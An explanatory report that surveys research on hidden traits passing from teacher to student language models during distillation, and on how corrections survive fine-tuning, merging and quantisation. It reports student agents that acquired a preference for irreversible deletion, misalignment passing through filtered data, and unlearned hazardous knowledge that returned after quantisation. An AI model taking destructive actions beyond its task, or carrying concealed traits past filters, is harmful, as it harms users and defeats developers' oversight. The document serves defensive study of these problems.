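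In another test by the same researchers, the teacher model had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student imitated only its outputs for digits. A small conventional network picked up about 41% of the confusion, and a convolutional network picked up almost none. How much of a flaw passes to the student therefore depends on how much of the teacher's change shows in the outputs the student imitates.

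Language-model students are usually trained only on the words or numbers that the teacher produced, not on its full set of probabilities. Liu and colleagues explain how these samples can still carry a trait. For each number sequence, they compared its probability under the prompt that creates the trait with its probability under neutral prompts. Sequences written under the trait prompt score higher on average, and theory shows that this difference can't be negative. The trait builds up from many slight influences, and a single sequence's score is a poor guide to its effect. At the start of training, the scores correlated only weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with how far each sequence moved the student towards the trait. When the researchers grouped sequences by score and trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85.

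### Agents that learn to delete

An agent that inherits a flaw can do damage directly. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* tested whether a student model learns a preference for deletion from a teacher model's plans for harmless tasks. The researchers trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right action, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that never call for deletion, such as listing directories or generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "remove" and "clean". The researchers trained the student, also a Llama-3.1-8B, only on the remaining plans.

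The researchers gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had violated the terms of service. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the model before training. Part of this increase was unrelated to the teacher's preference. The training plans were short and committed to one action immediately, and students copied that habit. A control student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials. The rate was 6.9% for another control student, whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible tools instead of destructive ones.

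The researchers then let the agents investigate before acting and ran their actions in a simulated environment. The biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 5.4% and 11.2% for the two controls. This is better evidence that the student had acquired the preference itself. Students nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

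Results varied greatly between training runs. In the ambiguous tasks, three students trained the same way chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. A developer who trains one student and sees little deletion can't conclude that the next will be safe. These figures come from a revised evaluation, which found smaller effects than an earlier one with only 20 tasks.

The researchers could not find what carried the preference. A language model that audited the filtered plans removed only one of 1,200, and the students trained afterwards were no safer. The filter itself may have left a signal in the data, because it discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', leaving an unusual selection of tasks. However, the preference also transferred in larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

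### Failed transfers and unstable results

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (September 2026) repeated the number experiment with models that anyone can download in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, found a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B, and saw almost none in Ministral 8B. They don't know why Ministral was barely affected.

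Results were mixed even for Qwen. A student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. The training also disrupted Qwen's behaviour more generally. Only about half of its answers about animals named a single favourite as requested, down from 99%. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers.

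Transfer depends on the training method as well as the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The trait transferred when the researchers trained adapters with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It did not transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent. Since the small-step proof assumes plain gradient descent, it cannot fully explain transfer in language models. The result also suggests that developers who train all of a student's weights face less risk, although Zhang and Chen's small networks did learn this way when all their weights were trained.

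A trait can also come and go during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tracked how likely students were to name the teacher's preferred animal and found sudden rises and reversals. Testing only the final student can therefore miss a trait that was strong earlier in training. Control students' preferences drifted too, so a change counts as transfer only if it exceeds the control's.

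Data can carry a trait even when a student trained on it fails to learn that trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, developed a method for finding the instruction behind a dataset by searching for the prompt that would make the original model most likely to write that data. In tests with four animals, the recovered prompt named the right one in 18 of 20 attempts. The method also identified the animal for some datasets from which students had not learned the trait, and small changes to the training made such students pick it up. Data that was harmless to one student could therefore pass the flaw to another trained differently. The method might help a developer inspect old data before reusing it, at least for traits that a prompt can describe.

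Developers should also test for flaws similar to the original one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, in experiments with favourite colours, that a student model can acquire a trait similar to its teacher's more strongly than it acquires the teacher's own trait.

### Phantom transfer between different base models

Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning can cross between unrelated models, partly because they use the term for different things. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary-looking answers can carry a teacher's liking for a person, country or religion into students from other model families. After training on answers from a Gemma 3 teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of answers to questions about its favourites and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%. Gemma 4 12B did so in only 6%, and control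 students never did. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the effect, even though some filters were given a full description of the attack.

Traits transfer through number sequences far less readily between model families. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on one another's number sequences, and in all six pairings the trait was weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. A Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time after learning from a Qwen teacher, but at most 0.4% of the time after learning from either of the others. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama student trained on one million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named cats in a few percent of answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student trained on the same sequences.

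These findings are compatible if prose and numbers carry traits differently. Models from different developers interpret prose in much the same way. In Draganov and colleagues' data, a teacher model that favoured the United Kingdom listed "bin liners", the British term for trash bags, among things people forget to buy for a party. One of the filters caught this example, but subtler ones may remain. A string of numbers has little shared meaning, so its influence depends mostly on the weights of the model that reads it.

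A commenter on the 2025 forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* suggests calling transfer through prose "subtle generalization" and reserving "subliminal learning" for transfer that stays within one base model. On that view, phantom transfer resembles the Google DeepMind and Conmy experiments. The distinction matters in practice because choosing a student model with a different base offers some protection when the training data is numbers, but much less when it is ordinary text.

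### Remedies and their costs

Since filters often fail, researchers have tried changing how the student trains. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose *liminal training*, which adds a penalty to the usual imitation error:

total error = imitation error + λ × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of the model it started as. The weight λ stays at its full value for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. This prevents the student from drifting far early on but lets it learn the task later.

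Liu and colleagues constrain only the student's movement towards a particular trait. They record how a prompt that creates the trait changes the original model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and use these changes to define a direction. During training, they measure how far the student has moved along that direction and penalise it only when it leaves a narrow band around its starting point.

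The table compares each method with ordinary training on the same data. For animal preferences under liminal training, it gives the average increase in the probability of naming the animal.

| Method and trait | Trait after ordinary training | Trait with the method | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liminal training, animals, five models | +3.3 points | +0.9 points | Maths accuracy rises 22.2 points instead of 23.0 |
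| Liminal training, answering in French, Qwen | 74.6% | 5.5% | Maths accuracy 51.8% instead of 59.1% |
| Trait-direction control, owls, Qwen | 30.7% | 1.7% | Almost none |
| Trait-direction control, owls, Llama | 17.8% | 0.6% | Accuracy on number sequences 4.3 points lower |
| Trait-direction control, misaligned answers, Qwen | 29.5% | 6.4% | None |

The average results for liminal training combine very different results from individual models. Llama lost 7.3 points of its improvement in maths, while Gemma still acquired about a third of the preference. The French test was not strictly subliminal, because the teacher's answers were visibly in French. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to test misalignment but couldn't reliably make their students acquire it, so they have no evidence that the method works on safety flaws. Liminal training also requires an extra calculation with the starting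 model at every training step.

The penalty's timing strongly affects how much accuracy the student loses. When the team applied the penalty only during the last pass, the student answered in French 39.1% of the time and its maths accuracy was just 42.0%. Liu and colleagues found that a general penalty on divergence lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it reduced misaligned answers as much as their own method did. They varied the strength of that penalty, and a better schedule might have reduced the loss. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* claims that regularisation, the broad class of techniques that includes such penalties, can strengthen the effect.

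Simpler measures have done worse. Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the prompts in the training data, but many students still acquired the trait. Freezing the model's early layers, so that training could not change them, removed only part of the trait, and freezing more layers reduced accuracy in maths further. Stopping training early did not prevent transfer either. Findings on paraphrasing conflict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which paraphrasing, or shuffling the numbers, destroyed the signal. But when Draganov and colleagues had another model rewrite every answer, the preference survived.

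Trait-direction control works only for traits that the developer knows to look for. This matters less when the developer has already found and corrected the flaw in the teacher, though the student may still acquire other traits that nobody is measuring. Both methods also depend on a sound starting model. If the student's starting weights already contain the flaw, a penalty for moving away from them will tend to preserve it.

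## Correcting a student after its teacher has been corrected

Once the shop has corrected its assistant, the owner of the phone app can train a new student on the assistant's new answers, continue training the old student on them, or retrain only the part of the student that the flaw affected. The owner's options depend on what they saved the first time.

| Choice | What the owner must have kept | What can go wrong |
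|---|---|---|
| Train a new student | Clean starting weights and the training prompts | It costs the most, and the starting weights may already contain the flaw |
| Continue training the old student | The student's current weights and prompts that cover the flaw | The flaw may become rare without leaving the weights, and other skills may fade |
| Retrain the affected part | The prompts, a record of which teacher taught which part, and checkpoints (saved intermediate states) from before the flaw | It works only if the owner planned for it, and it saves little if the flaw affects every part |

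All three also require a known version of the corrected teacher. If the owner's software calls the teacher by a name that always points to the latest version, such as "chat-latest", the new answers may come from several versions. Rollouts saved in the spring are still useful as a record of the prompts and of what the student learned, but the owner should not train on the answers in them again.

### A new student or more training for the old one

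Experiments on *unlearning*, which means making a trained model lose a particular skill or piece of knowledge, suggest what the extra work of training a new student achieves. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, treated Korean as the unwanted skill. They trained one small language model on English and Korean web pages and another on English pages only. They then used the English-only model to teach two students, one that started as a copy of the bilingual model and one that started from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost exactly.

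The team then trained both students on Korean text for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student recovered its Korean quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher did. Imitating a clean teacher had stopped the first student from using Korean, but the skill remained in its weights, and no test of its answers would have revealed this. The same happened with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

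Few model owners have a teacher that never had the flaw, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had learned the unwanted skill and then unlearned it by one of three standard methods. These teachers relearned the skill quickly, but students trained from random weights on their outputs relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. A new student can therefore retain less of a flaw than its teacher.

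The result depends on how well the teacher unlearned. One of the arithmetic teachers kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction while still getting 6.8% of multiplications and divisions right, and its student was less resistant to relearning. *DUET* (2026) tested a teacher that had unlearned too aggressively and lost much of its general knowledge. The student inherited that damage and did not forget the unwanted material effectively. When the student copied only the teacher's behaviour on the unwanted material, it forgot more but still did worse than a student with a better teacher.

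Lee and colleagues' students started from random weights, whereas most owners start from a pre-trained model. Whether that is a clean start depends on the flaw. A pre-trained model that was never trained on the shop's answers is a clean start for fixing the refund rule. If the flaw is knowledge of dangerous biology, the model may have learned it in pre-training, and returning to those weights would restore it.

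Lee and colleagues also propose a cheaper compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

The weights are unchanged when α is 0 and completely random when α and β are both 1. The damaged copy then trains to imitate the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the wanted skills. A higher α makes the unwanted skill harder to relearn but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computing. The results were worse on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pre-trained model from Google, which became more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge but scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired it with too little training.

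### What continued training can leave behind

Continued training takes little compute and can change behaviour very quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that were trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, and began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even when those answers came from a different field, though the paper warns that other kinds of bad behaviour may be harder to suppress. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B recovered within 40 examples, but that more bad data could misalign it again, which suggests that the repair was shallow.

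A repaired model can also behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles the old training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no harmful answers to the standard test questions. When an instruction prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the insecure code data, the rate rose about tenfold, though only to 0.41%. Most of these harmful answers came from two of the eight questions, but the original GPT-4o gave none. The owner of the phone app should therefore test refund questions in the wording and format of the spring training data, as well as in new ones.

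Continued training can also erase things the owner wants to keep. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found that students taught by several teachers in turn tend to lose what they learned from the earlier ones, particularly on subjects their own training data didn't cover. If the owner trains the app's model only on refund questions, the model may get worse at tracking parcels.

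One way to prevent this is to use the unrepaired model as a second teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which normally refuses harmful requests, on database queries mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. The fine-tuned model wrote 61% of queries correctly but also answered 62% of harmful requests. To repair it, they trained it to imitate the original Llama on harmful requests and its own unrepaired version on database queries. It then answered 2.4% of harmful requests and still wrote 63% of queries correctly.

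Those figures are for a repair that used the same prompt format as the harmful training. When the team repaired and tested the model in a plainer format, it answered 28% of harmful requests and wrote 57% of queries correctly. The format itself caused some of the harmful answers, because even the original Llama answered 19% of harmful requests in it. A rival method adds a precomputed "safety vector" to the weights. Under the same format mismatch, the model repaired this way answered 53% of harmful requests and wrote only 4% of queries correctly.

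When an owner resumes training a student from a checkpoint, the optimiser, the program that updates the weights, can also carry over the teacher's influence. Many optimisers keep a running average of recent updates, and developers often save it with the weights. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained small models on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls, then copied only this running average into a matching model that had trained on neutral numbers. The second model's outputs did not change at first. As it continued training on data unrelated to the teacher, its weights increasingly diverged from those of an untouched copy. The later training determined whether the copied average made the model favour owls more or less. Resetting the optimiser is a simple precaution, but it does not remove all of the teacher's influence, because the weights carried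 part of it too.

### Dividing a student before training it

Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, describe a way to prepare a student for later corrections. Their method, PURGE, replaces the single student with several smaller models and averages their predictions. Each model trains on its own share of the data, called a *shard*, and learns only from its own group of teachers.

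Training within a shard follows a fixed order:

1. The owner divides the shard into as many chunks as the group has teachers.
2. The first teacher labels the first chunk alone, the first two label the second chunk together, and so on until the whole group labels the last one.
3. The student model trains on the first chunk, then on the first two, then on the first three, until it has covered the whole shard. The owner can cut each chunk into smaller slices, and saves a checkpoint after every slice.

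If the third teacher in a group turns out to have learned from bad data, the first two chunks are unaffected because they contain none of its answers. The owner corrects the teacher, has the group relabel the third and later chunks, and resumes training from the checkpoint saved just before the third chunk. The other shards stay as they are.

Quan and colleagues designed PURGE to delete particular examples from a teacher's training data. It guarantees a student equivalent to one that those examples never influenced. An owner can therefore use it to correct a flaw only after tracing the flaw to particular examples.

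A student with eight shards might need 800 hours of computing to train, or 100 hours per shard. If each shard has one teacher, correcting a teacher means retraining one shard, which takes 100 hours. If each shard has four teachers, training on a shard has four stages, which cover one, two, three and four chunks and take 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours. Correcting the first teacher means repeating all four stages, which takes 100 hours. Correcting the second takes 90 hours, the third 70 and the fourth 40. The average is 75 hours, which makes PURGE 10.7 times as fast as full retraining, and Quan and colleagues' general formula gives the same result. But if one teacher in every group has the flaw, retraining takes 600 hours on average, and if it is the first teacher in each group, PURGE saves no time.

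Quan and colleagues tested PURGE on image classifiers. With 32 teachers, 32 student models and 100 simulated deletions, it retrained the student up to about 32 times as fast as retraining from scratch. This figure excludes the time needed to correct the teachers and relabel the data. On handwritten digits, the student's accuracy was 97.16%, against 97.08% for a student with the same number of shards that learned from all the teachers at once. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 83.09% and 83.44%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of images in 100 categories, both students reached 26% to 27%, and the teachers together reached 30.5%. Accuracy tends to fall as the number of shards rises, because each model is trained on less data.

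Gradually enlarging the group of teachers helps preserve accuracy. Using a different single teacher for each chunk instead made the labels change abruptly from one chunk to the next. With one student model and 32 teachers, this lowered accuracy on house numbers by 7.35%, compared with 0.18% for PURGE.

PURGE cannot repair a student trained in the usual way. The phone app's model has one set of weights, which every training example changed. The same assistant wrote the answers in all those examples, so only the starting weights are free of its influence. Running several models and averaging their predictions would also use more memory and computing power, which are scarce on a phone.

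### Who writes the answers

The owner must also decide whose answers the student trains on. In *off-policy* distillation, the student copies answers the teacher wrote. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word or only from the words the teacher chose, and both serve the same objective, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them word by word.

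The difference matters when a student makes mistakes that its teacher would not. Suppose the app's model begins an answer with "Since you bought the kettle six weeks ago, you can still". The corrected assistant would never write this, so its answers contain no example of recovering from it. In on-policy training, the assistant scores the student's sentence and gives "still" a low probability, which corrects the student at that word.

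*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two methods. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned to be safe during pre-training, from web pages that its developers had rewritten to remove or explain harmful content. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size (1.7 billion weights). All the models also received standard safety training. The team measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, before and after fine-tuning each model on school maths problems. General accuracy is the average score on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths.

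| Model | Attack success before maths training | Attack success after | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| Student without a teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Off-policy student of SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| On-policy student of SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| On-policy student of a teacher made safe after pre-training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |

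All the students looked safe at first, but only the on-policy student of SafeLM stayed reasonably safe after the maths training, and it lost no general accuracy even though SafeLM was much weaker. On-policy training also helped two larger students from another model family. After the maths training, attack success was 11.57% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 18.74% without a teacher, and 11.86% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 16.66%. General accuracy hardly changed in the smaller Llama and rose by 2.4 points in the larger one. The team did not report off-policy versions of these two models. When harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later training data, the 1.7B on-policy student was no safer than the one without a teacher.

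The last row of the table is the most relevant to owners whose teachers were flawed at first. Most developers, like the shop, correct a model by training it further, so their corrected models are more like the teacher made safe after pre-training than like SafeLM. On-policy distillation from that teacher gave no lasting protection.

The on-policy and off-policy students also used different measures of error, so the experiment changed two things at once. Let p be the student's probability for each possible next word and q the teacher's. The off-policy student minimised the sum of q log(q/p) over all words, and the on-policy student the sum of p log(p/q). If the app's model gives "60" and "30" a probability of 0.5 each, and the corrected assistant gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the off-policy error is 0.64 and the on-policy error is 1.61. The on-policy measure penalises a student more for favouring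 a word that the teacher almost rules out, which might account for some of the added safety.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied these factors separately in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The choice of error measure affected performance more clearly than who wrote the answers, and the learning rate determined how much the student forgot. By contrast, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) credits on-policy data with reducing forgetting, and finds that it can be enough to generate new answers only at the start of each pass through the data. The first study tested reasoning, not safety, so it does not show what protected Shang and colleagues' student. For now, on-policy training is worth trying if the owner can afford it, but it does not replace testing.

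Training a student on text it wrote itself does not protect it from flaws that remain in the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gave teachers hidden preferences and trained students on the teachers' probabilities for text the students had written. The students still acquired the preferences. The study also found that subliminal learning does not require teacher and student to share starting weights, pre-training data or even architecture, so choosing a student from another family offers less protection than earlier experiments suggested.

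Shang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation to remove knowledge. Their teacher had never learned about hazardous biology, because its developers had filtered that material out of its pre-training data. The student, Zephyr-7B-beta, already had the knowledge. After distillation it scored 31.32% on a test of hazardous biology, and fine-tuning on school maths raised this only to 31.97%. When the team instead made Zephyr unlearn the material directly, it scored 28.07% at first but 36.25% after the same maths training. The distilled student was more stable, though it still scored higher than its teacher, which got about 25%. This stability came with lower general accuracy, at 51.43% compared with 56.94% for the version that unlearned directly.

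This student had started as an existing model, yet the correction lasted, unlike in Lee and colleagues' experiment with the bilingual model. However, Lee and colleagues tested their students by training them on the material they were meant to have lost, whereas training on maths exercises only tests whether that material returns by accident. The distilled Zephyr might still relearn hazardous biology quickly if it were trained on a biology textbook.

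An owner should therefore retest a repaired student after every later fine-tuning, even when the new data is unrelated to the flaw. The tests should also cover abilities the owner wasn't trying to improve. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that a student can match its teacher's main score without keeping the teacher's other abilities. If the phone app's next update teaches its model about a new delivery service, the owner needs to test the model's answers about refunds again before releasing the update.

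## Carrying a correction to fine-tuned, merged and quantised copies

Fine-tunes, merged models and quantised copies start from their parent's weights, so they tend to keep the parent's weaknesses along with its skills. The partner firm that fine-tuned the shop's assistant for French can add the shop's correction to its own weights or redo its fine-tuning on the shop's corrected weights. Redoing it is not necessarily safer, because fine-tuning or quantising a corrected model can undo the correction.

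### Fine-tuning after a correction

Some of the most direct evidence comes from knowledge editing, methods that change individual facts in a model by calculating small adjustments to selected weights. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) edited facts in three models, fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits, then retested those facts. Fine-tuning weakened the edits in all but four cases. The largest loss was in Llama 2, after a method called AlphaEdit had changed 1,000 facts. The edits' success rate fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after the researchers trained an adapter on the edited model.

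The loss depends on the editing method. Fine-tuning removed AlphaEdit's changes more easily than those of an older method, MEMIT. AlphaEdit puts its changes where they will not disturb the model's existing knowledge, and the researchers argue that this also lets later training overwrite them. Fine-tuning also removed a larger share of the edits when there were more of them. In one of the exceptions, fine-tuning raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits by 3.37 percentage points, which the researchers found counterintuitive.

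Keeping an edit's subject out of the new training data doesn't guarantee that the edit will survive fine-tuning. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) removed every training example related to the edited facts, and some edits were still lost. How well they lasted depended on the editing method and the fine-tuning task. Training on the partner's French data could therefore bring back the 60-day rule, even if that data never mentions refunds.

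The shop corrected its assistant through further training rather than editing, and these experiments do not show how long such a correction lasts. Safety training can erode, as it did when Shang and colleagues trained their models on school maths.

Results from published models are more mixed. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared public models from two families with each family's official instruction-tuned model, scoring how safely they handled harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family averaged 4.9 points below the official one, though one of the eight was the raw pre-trained model, which had no safety training. Among the other seven, the worst scored 14.2 points below the official model and the best 6.2 points above it. Four Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes averaged 0.7 points above their official model, but they refused harmless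 requests much more often, and their score for answering those requests was 20.1 points lower. The selection favoured well-documented models and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so the averages do not describe public fine-tunes in general.

### Storing a corrected model at lower precision

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantisation could restore material that a model had unlearned. They applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then tested what the models still knew before and after quantisation. With the methods that also try to protect a model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. In one test on the novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. At 8 bits,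 the results stayed close to those at full precision.

The knowledge comes back because of rounding. A simple quantiser stores each weight w as

stored weight = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2ᴺ⁻¹.

N is the number of bits, and Δ is the gap between neighbouring values that the file can hold. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, and unlearning changes another weight from 0.52 to 0.54. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.1 and both values round to 0.5, so the change is lost. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and they round to 0.51875 and 0.5375, which preserves most of the change.

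Unlearning is especially vulnerable to quantisation because its methods deliberately change the weights very little. They use small training steps, and many also penalise any loss of performance on material the model should keep. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured the changes in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that had unlearned news articles. About 83% of the weights had not changed, and the average change was 0.00003. Adjacent 4-bit values were about 0.27 apart, so even the largest change, 0.0165, was only a sixteenth of that gap. More than 99.9% of the weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

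This is to be expected. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, the chance that a small change moves a weight across a boundary is the size of the change divided by the step size, which here is 0.00003/0.27, or about 1 in 9,000. However, Mishra and Mehreen used one step size for a whole weight matrix or the whole model. Many quantisation tools set a separate step size for each small block of weights, which makes the steps finer and should preserve more of the changes.

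Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most closely connected with the unwanted material. This helped the material stay forgotten at 4 bits, but the results depended heavily on the training settings and the models were unstable. Mishra and Mehreen instead penalise the model during unlearning unless its raw output scores on the unwanted examples differ from the original's by at least half a quantisation step. They report that the material stays forgotten at 4 bits, whereas models treated with earlier methods recover almost all of it.

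Their explanation for this is weaker than the result. They argue that separating the outputs forces the weights across rounding boundaries. But many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in an output, and rounding can erase every one of them, which is how ordinary unlearning fails.

A 4-bit copy of the shop's corrected assistant could have almost the same weights as a 4-bit copy of the flawed one, so replacing the old file might not remove the flaw. This is less likely if the correction changes the weights more, but neither study tested the correction of a single business rule. The shop can find out only by asking the 4-bit model about refunds, because a test of the full-precision model can't detect the problem.

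### Adding the correction to an existing fine-tune

If someone has both versions of the base model, they can calculate the correction and add it to a fine-tune:

corrected derivative = derivative + (corrected base − flawed base).

Take a model with only two weights. The flawed base is (1.0, 2.0), the corrected base is (0.7, 2.0), and the partner's French derivative is (1.1, 2.5). The correction is

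(0.7, 2.0) − (1.0, 2.0) = (−0.3, 0),

so the corrected derivative is

(1.1, 2.5) + (−0.3, 0) = (0.8, 2.5).

The partner would get the same result if it had kept the flawed base unchanged and stored its French training as an adapter. The adapter would contain the difference between the derivative and the flawed base, (0.1, 0.5). Loading it unchanged on the corrected base gives (0.7, 2.0) + (0.1, 0.5), which is again (0.8, 2.5). An adapter's owner therefore needs only the corrected base, while the owner of a full fine-tune needs both versions of the base and has to know which one the fine-tune started from.

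The addition is exact for the weights, but not for the model's behaviour. Suppose the two-weight model's output is the product of its weights. The flawed base gives 2.0, the correction alone lowers this to 1.4, and the French training alone raises it to 2.75. If the two effects added up, the corrected derivative would give 2.0 − 0.6 + 0.75 = 2.15, but it gives 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. The 0.15 difference comes from multiplying the two changes, −0.3 × 0.5. When both changes are small, such interactions are usually smaller still. When they are large, the model may lose some of its French or keep some of the flaw, so it must be tested for both.

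How much of the correction a merged model needs depends on how it was made. Suppose the partner averages its French model with another firm's German model. If both firms started from the flawed base, the average contains that base in full and needs the whole correction. If the other firm had already rebuilt its model on the corrected base, the average contains half the correction, which may not be enough to change the answer, so the other half must still be added.

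To correct a quantised copy, it is better to add the correction to the full-precision fine-tune and then quantise the result. If the owner instead adds a small correction to weights already stored at 4 bits, it may disappear when the weights are rounded again. An owner who has only the 4-bit file should get a corrected copy from whoever has the full-precision weights.

### Moving changes from one model version to another

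Larger experiments show that this arithmetic can work in real language models, although they transferred general skills rather than the correction of a flaw. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) used the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1, which Meta has published in both pre-trained and fine-tuned "Instruct" forms. They subtracted the pre-trained Llama 3.1 from its Instruct version to get a diff vector, then added that vector to the pre-trained Llama 3.0. They call this backporting, the programmers' term for adapting a newer fix to an older version of a program.

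The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Test | Pre-trained Llama 3.0 | With Llama 3.1's diff vector | Meta's Llama 3.0 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 55.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 17.3 | 44.7 | 28.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.7 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

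Without any training, the old model roughly matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.0 Instruct on everything except the science questions. Adding the older vector to the newer model, which the team calls recycling, also worked, but less consistently. Pre-trained Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.0's diff vector scored 83.3% on following instructions, slightly above Llama 3.1 Instruct's 80.5%. On the harder maths test it scored only 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for Llama 3.1 Instruct, and its general knowledge score fell from 66.8% to 65.1%.

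The team also tested a case close to the partner's. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8% to 43.2%. They then added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct, and its score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%. For Malagasy, the same procedure raised the newer model's score from 27.6% to 32.3%. It did not help with Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored 33.0%, more than the older model did after its Sinhala training. A partner should therefore check whether the new base still needs the old fine-tuning before transferring it.

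To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B. Three came from the main stage and two from a later stage with higher-quality, more specialised data. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same maths examples and added the resulting weight changes to the other checkpoints.

Transfer between the two late checkpoints worked very well. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school maths without fine-tuning, 75.5% after its own fine-tuning, and 77.1% with the fine-tuning changes from the checkpoint before it. But adding changes from a checkpoint midway through the main stage lowered its score to 17.3%. The early checkpoints gained something from one another's changes, but far less than from their own fine-tuning.

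The team concludes that transfer works best when two models are linearly connected, meaning that every model on the straight line between their weights also performs well. The receiving model must also be capable enough to use the transferred changes. The shop's corrected weights came from briefly training the flawed model further, so the two sets of weights are probably close together, which favours the transfer.

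A poor transfer can still give fine-tuning a useful starting point. The last OLMo checkpoint fell to 17.3% after the transfer, but when the team then fine-tuned it on the maths examples, it reached 78.7%, a higher score than fine-tuning from its original state produced. The partner could likewise add the correction first and then do a little more French training, as long as it tests the refund rule again afterwards.

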